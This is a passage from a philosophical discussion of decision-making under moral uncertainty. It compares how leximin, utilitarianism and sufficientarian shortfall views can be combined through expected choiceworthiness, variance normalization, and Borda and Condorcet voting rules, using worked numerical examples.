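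The Stanford Encyclopedia has another argument, based on what is good for each person. One option gives a benefit to one of n people, chosen at random. The other has a 1/n chance of giving everyone a slightly bigger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get more from the second option, so it looks better for everyone. But if n is huge, choosing it means giving up a certain benefit to someone for a tiny chance of a vast total benefit to many.

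There are also formal arguments against fanaticism. If it is true, under weak further assumptions some gambles are better than all their possible outcomes. Someone who ranks gambles this way will sometimes pay to avoid information, or make a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another available series. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines two further arguments in its favour. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend in strange ways on space and time, and Wilkinson argues that they must sometimes fail to rank gambles in the way they already know they would if they learned more.

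Even if these defences succeed, they don't show that a small credence in leximin should decide between A and B. Wilkinson claims that for any tiny probability, *some* gain is big enough to make up for it. For leximin to take over MEC, a gain of one unit for the worst-off person must be big enough, however small the probability and however large the utilitarian loss. That follows if utilitarianism belongs in a lower tier. But someone can accept fanaticism and put utilitarianism in the top tier, in which case MEC still favours B only if the credence in leximin is above 55/56.

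A theory can also be fanatical about ordinary risks, and leximin and the shortfall view differ in this respect. Wilkinson includes maximin among the views that become fanatical if we maximize expected value, and leximin's top tier works the same way. A one-in-a-million chance of putting the worst-off person at 10 million, and otherwise at 0, has an expected lowest level of 10, so it beats a guaranteed lowest level of 3. The shortfall view can't be fanatical in this way if the number of people is fixed and no one's wellbeing is ever below zero, because the total shortfall then has an upper limit. With three people and a threshold of 10, that limit is 30.

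This ceiling also limits the influence of the pure shortfall view, which has only one tier. If a unit of wellbeing below the threshold counts equally on both theories, a credence of 0.1 in the pure view cannot outweigh a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism when more than about 3.3 units of total wellbeing are at stake. The worry in this case is that sufficientarianism would have too little influence.

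People who accept infinite stakes would have to accept them for other theories too. Baker thinks they would need to make finding the most plausible infinite-stakes theory a top priority, and that the search would soon lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. They would then have to live by whatever they found. Leximin would be one of many candidates, and a theory with salvation or damnation at stake could well outweigh it. So even someone who wanted the interests of the worst off to be decisive would have little reason to expect that from MEC with infinite stakes.

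## What happens if their stakes are rescaled by a statistic?

If leximin has infinite stakes, a tiny credence in it can override utilitarianism. We could prevent this by choosing units that give theories equal influence whenever they have equal credence. Statistical normalization does this by rescaling each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount. It works fairly well for the pure shortfall view but badly for leximin, which has no single score to rescale. The obvious substitutes for such a score erase leximin's distinctions, remove its absolute priority or depend on an arbitrary scale.

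### Equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, start from a "principle of equal say", on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. They illustrate what can go wrong without it using total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by total wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by average wellbeing. If we assume that the stakes in a world with one person are the same on both theories, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population size, because real populations are in the billions. If we instead assume that the stakes are the same in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost all of these decisions.

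Their remedy is variance normalization. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For each theory, we subtract the mean score from each option's score and divide the result by the standard deviation. Every theory's scores then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we apply MEC to them as usual. In the running example, the utilitarian totals of 82, 27, 57 and 19 have a mean of 46.25 and a standard deviation of about 25. A's normalized score is therefore (82 − 46.25)/25, or about 1.43.

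Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed equalizing the range, the gap between a theory's best and worst options. Andrew Sepielli objected that this choice was arbitrary, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that it also fails to give theories equal say. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids lying, and the rest in a bounded utilitarianism on which the best option is as good as ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have the same range, lying is as bad on absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are on utilitarianism. Then she shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism were only one in a hundred million.

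The range depends only on the two most extreme options, but variance depends on all of them. Absolutism puts almost every option near one extreme or the other, while the bounded utilitarianism puts almost all of them in the middle, so normalizing by variance makes absolutism's range much smaller than utilitarianism's.

There are two more formal arguments for variance. The first notes that a theory has no influence on MEC if it gives every option the same score, so we could measure its influence by how far its scores are from uniform. If we treat the scores x₁ to xₙ as the coordinates of a point, its straight-line distance from the nearest uniform point is

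√[(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²],

where m is the mean score. For a fixed number of options, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal variance are equally far from uniform. Other definitions of distance lead to other statistics, including the range, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one. The second argument imagines that we don't yet know how we will divide our credence. A tiny increase in our credence in a theory should then improve the expected decision, as that theory scores it, by the same amount whichever theory we pick. They prove that only variance normalization has this property.

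Variance depends on how we count options. If we can carry out policy D in two trivially different ways, counting them separately changes every theory's mean and variance. MacAskill and colleagues solve this with a measure, which gives each option a share of the space of options. Splitting an option splits its share, so the variance stays the same. A measure also lets the method handle infinitely many options, provided that extreme scores are rare enough for the variance to be finite.

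### Why a list of tiers has no variance

Leximin gives each option a list, such as (2, 40, 40) for A, and each tier has its own variance. Combining these variances into one number would require a finite exchange rate between tiers, which absolute priority rules out.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord assume that every theory has an interval scale. Because absolutism is hard to put on such a scale, they replace it in one example with a "near-absolutist" theory, on which a lie is permissible if it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney doubts that any general principle could extend variance normalization to theories with several dimensions of choiceworthiness. Applying variance normalization to leximin therefore requires either replacing leximin with theories that have a single score or treating its tiers separately.

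### Normalizing the Atkinson family

The Atkinson family of prioritarian theories could supply the replacements, since their rankings approach leximin's as inequality aversion r increases. For each value of r, we can divide the theory's scores by their standard deviation, and then let r grow. This seems promising because the result no longer depends on the choice of reference level. Changing that level multiplies all of a theory's scores by the same number, which the division cancels.

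D now creates a problem because its worst-off person is at level 1, while the worst-off people in the other policies are at 2 or 3. At r = 10, the penalties at levels 1, 2 and 3 are in the proportion 1 to 0.002 to 0.00005. D's score is therefore far below the others, which are almost equal by comparison. As r increases without limit, the relative scores of A, B, C and D approach 0, 0, 0 and −1. Normalizing these gives 0.577 for A, B and C and −1.732 for D.

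| Policy | Utilitarianism | Atkinson limit | Utilitarianism without D | Atkinson limit without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.428 | 0.577 | 1.186 | −1.414 |
| B | −0.769 | 0.577 | −1.260 | 0.707 |
| C | 0.429 | 0.577 | 0.074 | 0.707 |
| D | −1.089 | −1.732 | – | – |

If all four policies are available, A, B and C tie in the Atkinson limit, so their ranking depends on utilitarianism, and A comes first at any credence in leximin below 1. At finite values of r, making the Atkinson theory more averse to inequality also gives it less influence over the choice between these three serious options. C overtakes A at a credence of 0.79 in the theory if r = 2, 0.89 if r = 5 and 0.996 if r = 10.

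Nobody would choose D, but removing it makes A the outlier, and C then beats A once the credence in leximin is above about 0.34. B, which leximin ranks first, still never wins outright, because it ties with C in the limit and utilitarianism ranks C above B. Even at r = 10, B beats C only if the credence in the Atkinson theory is above 0.999998.

Someone with a credence of 0.4 in leximin should therefore choose A from all four policies, but C if D is unavailable. If B is unavailable too, they should choose A again. With only two options left, each theory's normalized scores are 1 and −1, so they should choose the option ranked higher by the theory in which they have more credence, however much is at stake.

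Rescaling by the range has the same defect. In the limit, A, B and C all get the top score and D gets the bottom score. Giving D a smaller share of the measure doesn't help either. If D's share is s, then A, B and C each get √(s/(1 − s)) in the limit, so they tie for any s above zero.

Tarsney describes a milder version of the problem for ordinary theories. Suppose there are nine reasonable options and one terrible one, which every theory ranks last. For half the theories, the gap between the best option and the terrible one is about 10 times the gap between the best and the second-worst. For the other half, it is 10 billion times that gap. Variance normalization gives the second group almost no influence on the choice among the nine reasonable options. Some sensitivity to irrelevant options may be unavoidable. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization can satisfy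 a Pareto condition, prevent one theory from dictating the result, and be independent of irrelevant alternatives. But the effect on leximin is unusually severe, since D removes all of leximin's influence on the choice among the other three policies.

### Normalizing over all possible decisions

These calculations use a "narrow" normalization, which covers only the options on offer. A "broad" one covers all the options that a person might ever face. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad version, partly because narrow versions can produce cycles. Suppose someone divides their credence equally among three theories:

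- leximin, which ranks B above C above A
- the headcount view with its tie-break, which ranks A above B above C
- prioritarianism with r = 1.7, which ranks C above A above B.

In a choice between two policies, the policy that two theories prefer wins. So this person should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version. Their main practical reason is that nobody knows where an option falls among all possible options, so nobody could apply the broad version. They also doubt that people with cyclical preferences are as easy to exploit as philosophers often suppose.

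The broad version would stop D's availability from affecting the choice between A and C. But many possible options leave someone even worse off than D does. If we use a measure on which each person's level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 45, the variance of the Atkinson score is infinite whenever r is 1.5 or more. B doesn't overtake A until r is about 1.83, so every theory in the family that ranks B above A has infinite variance. Setting a minimum level of wellbeing above zero would make the variance finite, but if the minimum is below 2, options close to it would have the same effect as D in the limit.

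### Normalizing each tier separately

We could instead keep leximin's tiers and normalize each one. The lowest levels under A, B, C and D are 2, 3, 3 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The second-lowest levels are 40, 12, 9 and 9, with a standard deviation of 13.0, and the highest are 40, 12, 45 and 9, with a standard deviation of 16.1.

If we add up the normalized figures, A scores 2.26, C scores 1.40, B scores −0.42 and D scores −3.24. This is the utilitarian ranking, so even someone certain of leximin would have to choose A. One unit for the worst-off person now counts as much as 15.7 units for the second worst off or 19.5 for the best off. This gives the worst-off person a lot of priority, but not absolute priority, and the exchange rates come entirely from the four policies that happened to be available.

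Keeping the tiers in order preserves absolute priority, but rescaling a tier then doesn't change how leximin ranks anything. Rescaling matters only when we combine leximin with utilitarianism, which still requires choosing a tier for utilitarianism. If we put utilitarianism in a lower tier, any credence in leximin ranks B above A, as before. If we put it in the top tier, B scores 1.21 higher than A on leximin and 2.20 lower on utilitarianism, so B ranks above A if the credence in leximin is above 0.65.

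This is more even-handed than the credence of 0.98 that B needed when a unit in the top tier counted equally on both theories. But it depends on how we scale the lowest levels, which leximin leaves open. Cubing the levels before normalizing reduces the required credence to 0.57. Other increasing transformations can produce any figure between about 0.52 and 1, and the Atkinson limit is at the top of that range. Rescaling doesn't help the lower tiers, since any credence in top-tier utilitarianism still puts C above B.

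### Normalizing the shortfall view

The pure shortfall view, with no tie-break, has a single interval scale, so it needs none of these repairs. The shortfalls of 8, 7, 8 and 11 have a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Since a smaller shortfall is better, the normalized scores are 0.33 for A, 1 for B, 0.33 for C and −1.67 for D. B leads A by 0.67 and comes first once credence in the shortfall view is above 0.77.

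The required credence was 0.98 when one unit of shortfall counted the same as one unit of utilitarian wellbeing. Equal say therefore partly addresses the worry that a theory with such limited stakes would hardly ever affect a decision. The result still depends on D, since removing D lowers the required credence to 0.54. But B ranks above both A and C with or without D.

Taking a limit also works for the shortfall-weight family. Increasing the weight k on units below the threshold magnifies all differences in shortfall by the same factor, so the normalized scores approach those of the pure view. In the Atkinson family, by contrast, increasing r magnifies differences at the bottom much more than differences higher up, which is why D could overwhelm everything else.

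The broad version is also easier to define. If no one is below zero, the total shortfall has an upper limit, so its variance is finite on any measure.

The narrow version has a drawback even for this well-behaved theory. Suppose the only options are (10, 10, 10) and (9.999, 1,000, 1,000). Their shortfalls differ by 0.001 and their totals by almost 1,980. Under each theory, the better option gets a normalized score of 1 and the other gets −1, so someone with a credence of 0.51 in the shortfall view should choose the first option. Raising 9.999 to 10 would make the shortfalls equal, and the second option would then win because of its higher total.

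### Is equal say blind to real differences in stakes?

Baker thinks this kind of insensitivity makes normalization unacceptable. He imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in need and Dudeism, a religion that is modelled on the main character of *The Big Lebowski* and advises people to take it easy. If they give the two views equal credence, they should surely spend much more of their time and money on helping others than on bowling and drinking White Russians. But normalization gives Dudeism equal weight. Baker concludes that MEC struggles to respond to high stakes without letting a barely credible theory with enormous stakes determine its verdicts.

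Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, looks for a compromise in which each theory divides the same total number of points among the options, but a theory with more at stake can divide them less evenly. For example, suppose the options are a world of a trillion people at welfare level 100 and a world of a hundred people at level 101. Total utilitarianism gives almost all its points to the larger world, while average utilitarianism splits its points almost equally.

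However, the split depends on where each theory's zero is, which doesn't matter in ordinary MEC. Suppose utilitarianism divides its points in proportion to total wellbeing. If we measure the pure shortfall view's scores upwards from the maximum shortfall of 30, they are 22, 23, 22 and 19, and B beats A only if our credence in that view is above about 0.96. If we measure from D's shortfall of 11 instead, the scores are 3, 4, 3 and 0, and the threshold falls to 0.75. Leicht allows theories without a natural zero to use any valid starting point, so the method doesn't settle which threshold is right.

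A better reply to Baker is to restrict equal say to theories whose stakes we can't compare. MacAskill and colleagues agree that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if a theory really has low stakes, we should represent them as low. But if there is no fact about how two theories' stakes compare, neither can have higher stakes than the other. We still need some unit to decide, and a unit that systematically favours one theory would be hard to justify, so equal say is a reasonable default. The example of Singer and Dudeism isn't a good counterexample to this restricted claim, because it is persuasive only if we can tell that Singer's view has more at stake.

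The restriction matters for people who are unsure about the sufficientarian threshold. Pure shortfall views with thresholds of 10 and 40 naturally share a unit of shortfall, which is why B beat A only when the credence ratio in favour of the lower threshold was more than 55 to 1. Normalizing the two views separately reduces that ratio to about 3.4, because it makes a unit below 10 matter 16 times as much on the lower-threshold view as on the other. MacAskill and colleagues would instead keep comparable theories like these on their shared scale and normalize them as a group against any theory not comparable with them.

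Leximin and utilitarianism are much better candidates for the default, since neither theory determines how their stakes compare. But variance normalization supplies only the missing unit between theories. It can't supply a scale within leximin, and the credence required for B to beat A depends on that scale.

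## Does it help to treat them as rankings and let theories vote?

The treatments so far all represent leximin with numbers that don't come from leximin itself. We could instead accept that leximin only ranks options, and look for a decision rule that needs only rankings. In an election, voters rank the candidates without reporting how much they prefer one to another, and a voting rule turns the ballots into a result. If we treat each moral theory as a voter and weight its ballot by our credence in it, leximin can affect a decision without infinite stakes or an exchange rate.

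Treating the theories as rankings and letting them vote prevents swamping, and a ranking represents leximin fairly accurately. But the results of the best-known version depend heavily on how we count options, and every version ignores the sizes of shortfalls, which are meaningful on the shortfall view.

### The ordinal reading

MacAskill and colleagues suggest reading absolutist theories as ordinal. Their example is Kant's ethics, which ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need. They don't think it makes sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and failing to help. Kant's ethics also violates continuity, so we can't measure the gaps by asking which risks it permits.

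On this reading, an absolute ban on lying ranks lying last but doesn't make it infinitely bad. Doug can save ten lives by lying and has a credence of 0.01 in absolutism. He should then lie, because his other 0.99 is in the theory that favours lying.

Leximin seems at least as suited as Kant's ethics to being treated as a ranking. It uses only information about who is worse off than whom, and it violates continuity too. Lists of utilities can represent a theory that violates continuity, but leximin doesn't supply units for those utilities.

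### The Borda rule

The voting rule that MacAskill and colleagues recommend is the Borda rule. For each theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options below it in the theory's ranking minus the number above it. We multiply each theory's scores by our credence in it and add up the results:

S(X) = p₁ × (below₁ − above₁) + p₂ × (below₂ − above₂) + …

The option with the highest total wins. Subtracting the number of options above matters only when a theory has ties, because without ties, counting only the options below gives the same ranking.

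Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in leximin and 0.3 in the shortfall view with its tie-break. For each policy, the table gives the number of policies that rank below it on each theory.

| Policy | Utilitarianism (0.4) | Leximin (0.3) | Shortfall view (0.3) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

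B wins narrowly, and not because leximin or the shortfall view has enormous stakes. A overtakes B once the credence in utilitarianism exceeds about 0.43, if the remaining credence is split equally between the other two theories. A credence of one in a billion in leximin can change a policy's score by at most three billionths, so it matters only when policies are almost tied.

### Why this voting rule?

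A simpler rule is My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be best. MacAskill and colleagues reject it using the case of Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. She can convict him, call a retrial or acquit him. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die.

| Julia's credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.35 in a form of utilitarianism | Convict, retrial, acquit |
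| 0.34 in common-sense morality | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| 0.31 in a deontological theory | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Under My Favourite Option, she should convict, although nearly two thirds of her credence is in theories that rank convicting last. A retrial is almost as likely to be best and is certain to be at least second best. It wins under the Borda rule, with a score of 1.34 against 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting.

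Policy C can have the same role as the retrial. Suppose the credences are 0.4 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in leximin and 0.25 in prioritarianism with an inequality aversion of 2. This form of prioritarianism ranks the policies C, B, A, D. My Favourite Option picks A, while the Borda rule picks C, which ranks first or second on all three theories.

MacAskill and colleagues also think any acceptable rule must satisfy "Updating Consistency". This means that if we become more confident in a theory, and reduce our other credences in proportion, the resulting ranking of the options shouldn't get worse according to that theory. Among the voting systems that people usually take seriously, only scoring rules have this property. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking and adds them up.

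Many scoring rules have it, though, and the choice between them matters. Borda awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four positions. If we award 3, 2.5, 1 and 0 instead, A beats B by 2.25 to 2.2. MacAskill and colleagues single out Borda's equal steps by adding a condition called Cancellation. Under this condition, all the options are equally appropriate if, for every pair, we think each option is equally likely to be the better one. The mathematician Peyton Young proved that Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies the voting version of this condition.

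Cancellation is easier to doubt than Updating Consistency. If we leave out D, utilitarianism ranks the policies A, C, B and leximin ranks them in reverse. Under Cancellation, someone with a credence of 0.5 in each theory should be indifferent between all three. Many people would choose C, since neither theory ranks it last. It has the same lowest level as B and 30 more units in total. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favouring the middle option is the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion, and that people who are neutral about risk when they use MEC should be neutral here too. That is consistent, but it gives people who don't already accept risk neutrality no independent reason to accept equal steps.

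Critics often reject the Borda rule for elections because voters can gain so much by misreporting their rankings. This objection doesn't apply here, because the person considering the theories works out each theory's ranking directly rather than relying on a voter to report it.

### Near-copies

A more serious problem appears if we add two policies that hardly differ from C, with wellbeing levels of (3, 9, 44) and (3, 9, 43). Every theory ranks them directly below C.

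| Policy | Score with four policies | Score with the near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| (3, 9, 44) | – | 2.7 |
| (3, 9, 43) | – | 1.7 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

C goes from third place to first. Nobody would choose either of the new policies, since C is better for one person and worse for no one. But each of them gives C an extra point under every theory, while B gains nothing under utilitarianism and A gains nothing under leximin. A civil servant who wanted C could get it by adding two slightly worse versions of it to the list.

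MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same problem with exact copies of an option. Sophie can flick a switch to divert a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. For one set of credences, flicking the switch wins if there is one way to do it, but doing nothing wins if she can flick it either left or right. Their remedy is to use the measure they also use for variance normalization. An option's Borda score becomes the share of the space of options ranked below it minus the share ranked above it, and Sophie should then flick the switch however many ways there are to do it.

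The remedy is less complete for near-copies. Suppose each of the four original policies has a share of a quarter. Then A scores 0.30, B 0.35 and C 0.10. If we split C's quarter equally among C and its two near-copies, A and B keep their scores, but C rises to 0.27 because it ranks above the near-copies, which now hold two thirds of its former share. Adding more near-copies can bring C's score as close as we like to B's 0.35, but never equal to it.

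So B still wins, but only because of the particular credences. If they are 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, B wins when C is a single option but loses to C if we divide C's quarter among eleven versions, with the best-off person at 45, 44.9, 44.8 and so on down to 44.

The shares also affect the result. With the original credences, B beats A only if C has a smaller share than A and B combined. C lies between A and B on both utilitarianism and leximin, so a bigger share for C widens the gap between A and B on both theories. This benefits A overall because utilitarianism has the higher credence. Whether we should help the worst-off person at the expense of the other two therefore depends on how much of the space of options a third policy takes up.

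It is hard to see what could determine the right measure. If C stands for a range of tax rates, we could measure the range in percentage points, in revenue or in the number of distinct laws that would produce it. But giving legislators more ways to carry out C does not make A a better policy. Tarsney thinks it would be extremely difficult to define a principled, general measure that avoids implausible practical conclusions.

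We could try to avoid dependence on the available options by scoring each policy against every possible distribution, but then policies that leximin ranks differently can get the same score. Suppose the measure makes each person's level equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 45. Leximin then ranks A above about 12.7% of possible distributions, and B and C above exactly the same share, about 18.7%. B and C tie because only distributions whose lowest level is exactly 3 can lie between them, and together those distributions have a share of zero.

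The Borda rule therefore replaces leximin with maximin, and C ranks above B given any credence in utilitarianism. Another measure might separate this pair, but no measure could separate every pair, because a Borda score is a single real number and so the earlier impossibility result applies. When few options are available, that result does not apply to the version that uses only those options, but near-copies affect this version most.

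### Do ranks smuggle in sizes?

Tarsney's other main objection, in *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), is that the Borda rule doesn't really treat theories as ordinal. Tarsney asks why a theory should give exactly twice as many points to the option it ranks third-to-last as to the one it ranks second-to-last, if the ranking contains no information about how much better one option is than another. Equal steps between ranks would make sense as an estimate of hidden quantities, but not if those quantities don't exist.

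The best case for the Borda rule in elections relies on hidden quantities. In *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, Maskin (2022) considers an electorate in which 45% of voters prefer x to y and 55% prefer y to x. If the 45% rank a third candidate z between x and y, while the 55% rank z last, x wins under the Borda rule. If everyone ranks z last, y wins, although no one has changed their mind about x and y. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives condition rules out such reversals.

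Maskin defends them on the grounds that a voter who puts z between x and y probably has a stronger preference between x and y. If an observer treats the voter's utilities for the three candidates as independent draws from the same distribution, the expected gap between x and y is larger when z falls between them. Maskin proposes a weaker condition, under which the social ranking of x and y may also depend on how many candidates each voter puts between them. Only the Borda rule satisfies this condition together with some modest assumptions, such as treating all voters and all candidates equally.

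This argument doesn't work for leximin. C's place between B and A isn't evidence that B is much better than A, because leximin's ranking has no hidden strengths behind it. The shortfall view does have sizes, but we already know them. B has one unit less shortfall than A, A has the same shortfall as C, and C has three units less than D. The Borda rule treats all three steps as equal, so it gets these sizes wrong. It also assigns sizes to the steps in leximin's ranking, which have none.

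MacAskill and colleagues defend Borda scores only as a way of reaching a decision. They do not claim that the scores measure choiceworthiness, which they say would be to pretend that ordinal theories are really cardinal. Tarsney concedes that the charge of arbitrariness is "hard to make stick", since nearly any rule can be given some justification, and that equal steps are a particularly natural choice. The Borda rule is also the only scoring rule that meets certain attractive conditions, such as never choosing an option that would lose to every other option in a head-to-head vote.

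However, the sizes become harder to explain away when theories have ties. MacAskill and colleagues would rescale each theory's Borda scores to have the same variance, so that a theory with many ties doesn't lose influence. Tarsney objects that a ranking has no variance until someone turns it into numbers. He describes a case with a million options, only 100 of them serious. Nine theories rank all the options without ties, while a tenth ranks the 100 serious ones but treats the other 999,900 as equally bad.

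If we give each option the same share, equalizing the variance makes a step between two serious options count about 58 times as much on the tenth theory as on any of the others. With a credence of 0.1 in each theory, a step on the tenth counts over six times as much as a step on the other nine combined. Pure sufficientarian views also produce many ties. With a population of three, the pure headcount view sorts all policies into four classes, while leximin ties two policies only if they have the same levels in some order. These ties alone could raise or lower the headcount view's influence, depending on which policies are available.

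### The uncovered set

Condorcet methods use rankings to compare options two at a time, rather than awarding points for positions. One option beats another if we have more credence in theories that rank it higher than in theories that rank it lower. If an option beats every other, it is the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet method chooses it.

With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in utilitarianism, leximin and the shortfall view, B beats A by 0.6 to 0.4, beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, and beats D by 1 to 0. B is therefore the Condorcet winner. It also beats both near-copies of C by 0.6 to 0.4, so adding them makes no difference, and we don't need a measure.

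Sometimes no option beats all the others, and Condorcet methods differ about what to do then. Tarsney favours the McKelvey uncovered set. One option covers another if it meets three conditions:

- it beats the other option
- it beats everything that the other option beats
- everything that beats it also beats the other option.

The rule permits every option that no other option covers. In the example, B covers all the other policies, so only B is permissible.

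The rule is less decisive when the pairwise results form a cycle. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in leximin, 0.3 in the headcount view with its tie-break, and 0.3 in prioritarianism with an inequality aversion of 1.7. Leaving out D, which is last on all three views, the rankings are B, C, A for leximin, A, B, C for the headcount view, and C, A, B for prioritarianism. A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, B beats C by 0.7 to 0.3, and C beats A by 0.7 to 0.3.

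A doesn't cover B, because B beats C and A doesn't. For similar reasons B doesn't cover C, and C doesn't cover A. So all three policies are permissible. Near-copies of C still cause no trouble, because C covers each of them.

The Borda rule chooses B, with a score of 2.1 against 2.0 for C and 1.9 for A. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a hiring decision with the same structure, in which each option comes first, second and third once. They argue that the options are otherwise in symmetrical positions, so the ranking with the most credence should prevail. This seems right, and here it favours B, which leximin ranks first. The uncovered set cannot reflect the extra credence in leximin. But adding the two near-copies of C makes C the Borda winner, with 4.0 against 3.5 for B, so the Borda rule gives the intuitive answer only if the list of options is the right one.

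MacAskill and colleagues' main argument against Condorcet methods is that these methods violate Updating Consistency. Their example uses the Simpson–Kramer method, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Jane, a military commander, must get aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb a munitions factory, go in moderately armed, or arm her soldiers heavily. She divides her credence among five moral views, and the method selects arming the soldiers heavily.

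Jane then hears new arguments for a view on which heavy arms are the second-best option and bombing the factory is the third-best. She raises her credence in this view from 1/16 to 1/4 and lowers her credences in the other views in proportion. Under the method, she should now bomb the factory. Her greater confidence in the view has led to a choice that the view ranks lower. Under the Borda rule, the same change moves her from bombing the hospital, which the view ranks last, to heavy arms.

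The uncovered set also does well in this case. At first it permits every option except going in moderately armed, which the view ranks highest. After Jane changes her credences, it permits that option and rules out bombing the factory. However, Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method that picks a single winner sometimes has the defect that MacAskill and colleagues describe. The uncovered set avoids this result by leaving several options open. If Jane used a further rule to choose between them, Moulin's proof would apply to the combined method.

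Condorcet methods also give minority theories less influence than the Borda rule does. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism and 0.49 in prioritarianism with an inequality aversion of 2, which ranks the policies C, B, A, D. A beats every other policy by 0.51 to 0.49 or more, so the uncovered set contains only A. The Borda rule selects C, which scores 2.49 to A's 2.02, because C is best on one theory and second best on the other. More generally, if a theory has more than half of someone's credence, a Condorcet method always selects the option that theory ranks first, regardless of the other theories.

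MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the choice between the Condorcet and Borda approaches with a tennis tournament in which one player narrowly beats everyone, while another narrowly loses to that player but thrashes all the rest. They admit that it isn't obvious which player did better. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) describes a similar trade-off for voting in general, in which the Borda approach has "severe reliability issues" and the Condorcet approach may use too little information.

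For someone unsure about leximin, the Condorcet approach seems safer. The information it ignores is mostly how many options lie between two others, which means very little on leximin. However, the approach sometimes does not produce a recommendation, as in the cycle, where the person must choose between A, B and C in some other way.

### Is the ordinal reading faithful?

A ranking describes leximin almost completely, though it may leave out how much more important some of leximin's preferences are than others. Leximin prefers C to A because the worst-off person is better off in C, and B to C only because the second-worst-off person is better off in B. A follower of leximin would probably say that the first reason is much more important. But the Borda rule gives both preferences one point, and a Condorcet method gives each the same weight in its own head-to-head vote.

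A bigger complaint for followers of leximin may be that the vote lets other theories override an absolute priority. With a credence of 0.49 in leximin and 0.51 in utilitarianism, A wins under both voting rules. The person must then make the worst-off member of society worse off to benefit people who are far better off, despite thinking it almost as likely as not that no benefit could justify this.

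Defenders of the ordinal reading can reply that leximin's absolute priority applies between people. If leximin is true, a gain to the worst off outweighs any gain to the better off, but this implies nothing about how much weight someone who doesn't know which theory is true should give leximin against utilitarianism. Similarly, a voter who cares about one issue above all others still has only one vote. Utilitarianism is just as uncompromising, since it rules out even a slight extra concern for the worst off, yet nobody infers that it should override leximin at every credence.

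This reply is convincing for leximin. The alternative was to turn its priority for the worst off into infinite or enormous stakes, and leximin doesn't imply either. The reply doesn't show that the ordinary Borda weights are correct, but it removes the suspicion that outvoting leximin must misrepresent it.

The reply doesn't help with the shortfall view, because distances below the threshold have sizes, which the pure shortfall view measures on an interval scale and the Borda rule ignores. Suppose we improve B so that its worst-off person is at 9.9 instead of 3. The total shortfall falls from 7 to 0.1, compared with 8 under A, so B now almost eliminates the problem that sufficientarians care about most. But B was already first on the shortfall view, and its position on utilitarianism and leximin doesn't change either. Under the Borda rule, someone with a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism,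 0.2 in leximin and 0.3 in the shortfall view should therefore choose A by 2.3 to 2.0 in both cases.

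## How can a ranking be combined with a theory that measures differences?

A voting rule treats utilitarianism and leximin alike by ignoring the utilitarian totals. But by those totals, A is better than C by 25 units of wellbeing and better than B by 55, and someone who finds utilitarianism plausible may well think these differences should count. Leximin only ranks the options, so it has no comparable figures. Theories supply different kinds of information, and no single rule for combining them suits every kind. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity.

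Tarsney compares three responses. Structural enrichment adds magnitudes to theories that lack them. Structural depletion ignores magnitudes that only some theories have. Multi-stage aggregation first combines theories of the same kind, then combines the results. The choice among the three makes little difference for someone unsure only between utilitarianism and leximin, because the theory with clearly more credence determines the result under all three. The choice makes a big difference once the shortfall view is included.

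One could also deny that the problem arises by holding that it is irrational to have any credence in theories that violate the axioms of expected utility theory. Every theory that a rational person took seriously would then have an interval scale, and leximin would be excluded because it violates continuity. Tarsney knows of nobody who has explicitly defended this view, and it is hard to believe. Philosophers and economists have argued about these axioms for decades, so it is hardly irrational to doubt them.

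### Adding magnitudes to leximin

MacAskill and colleagues "very tentatively" endorse the best-developed form of enrichment. We give each policy a Borda score based on leximin's ranking, rescale these scores to have the same variance as the utilitarian totals, and choose the policy with the highest average score, weighted by credence.

| Policy | Utilitarian total | Normalized total | Leximin's Borda score | Normalized Borda score |
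|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1.43 | −1 | −0.45 |
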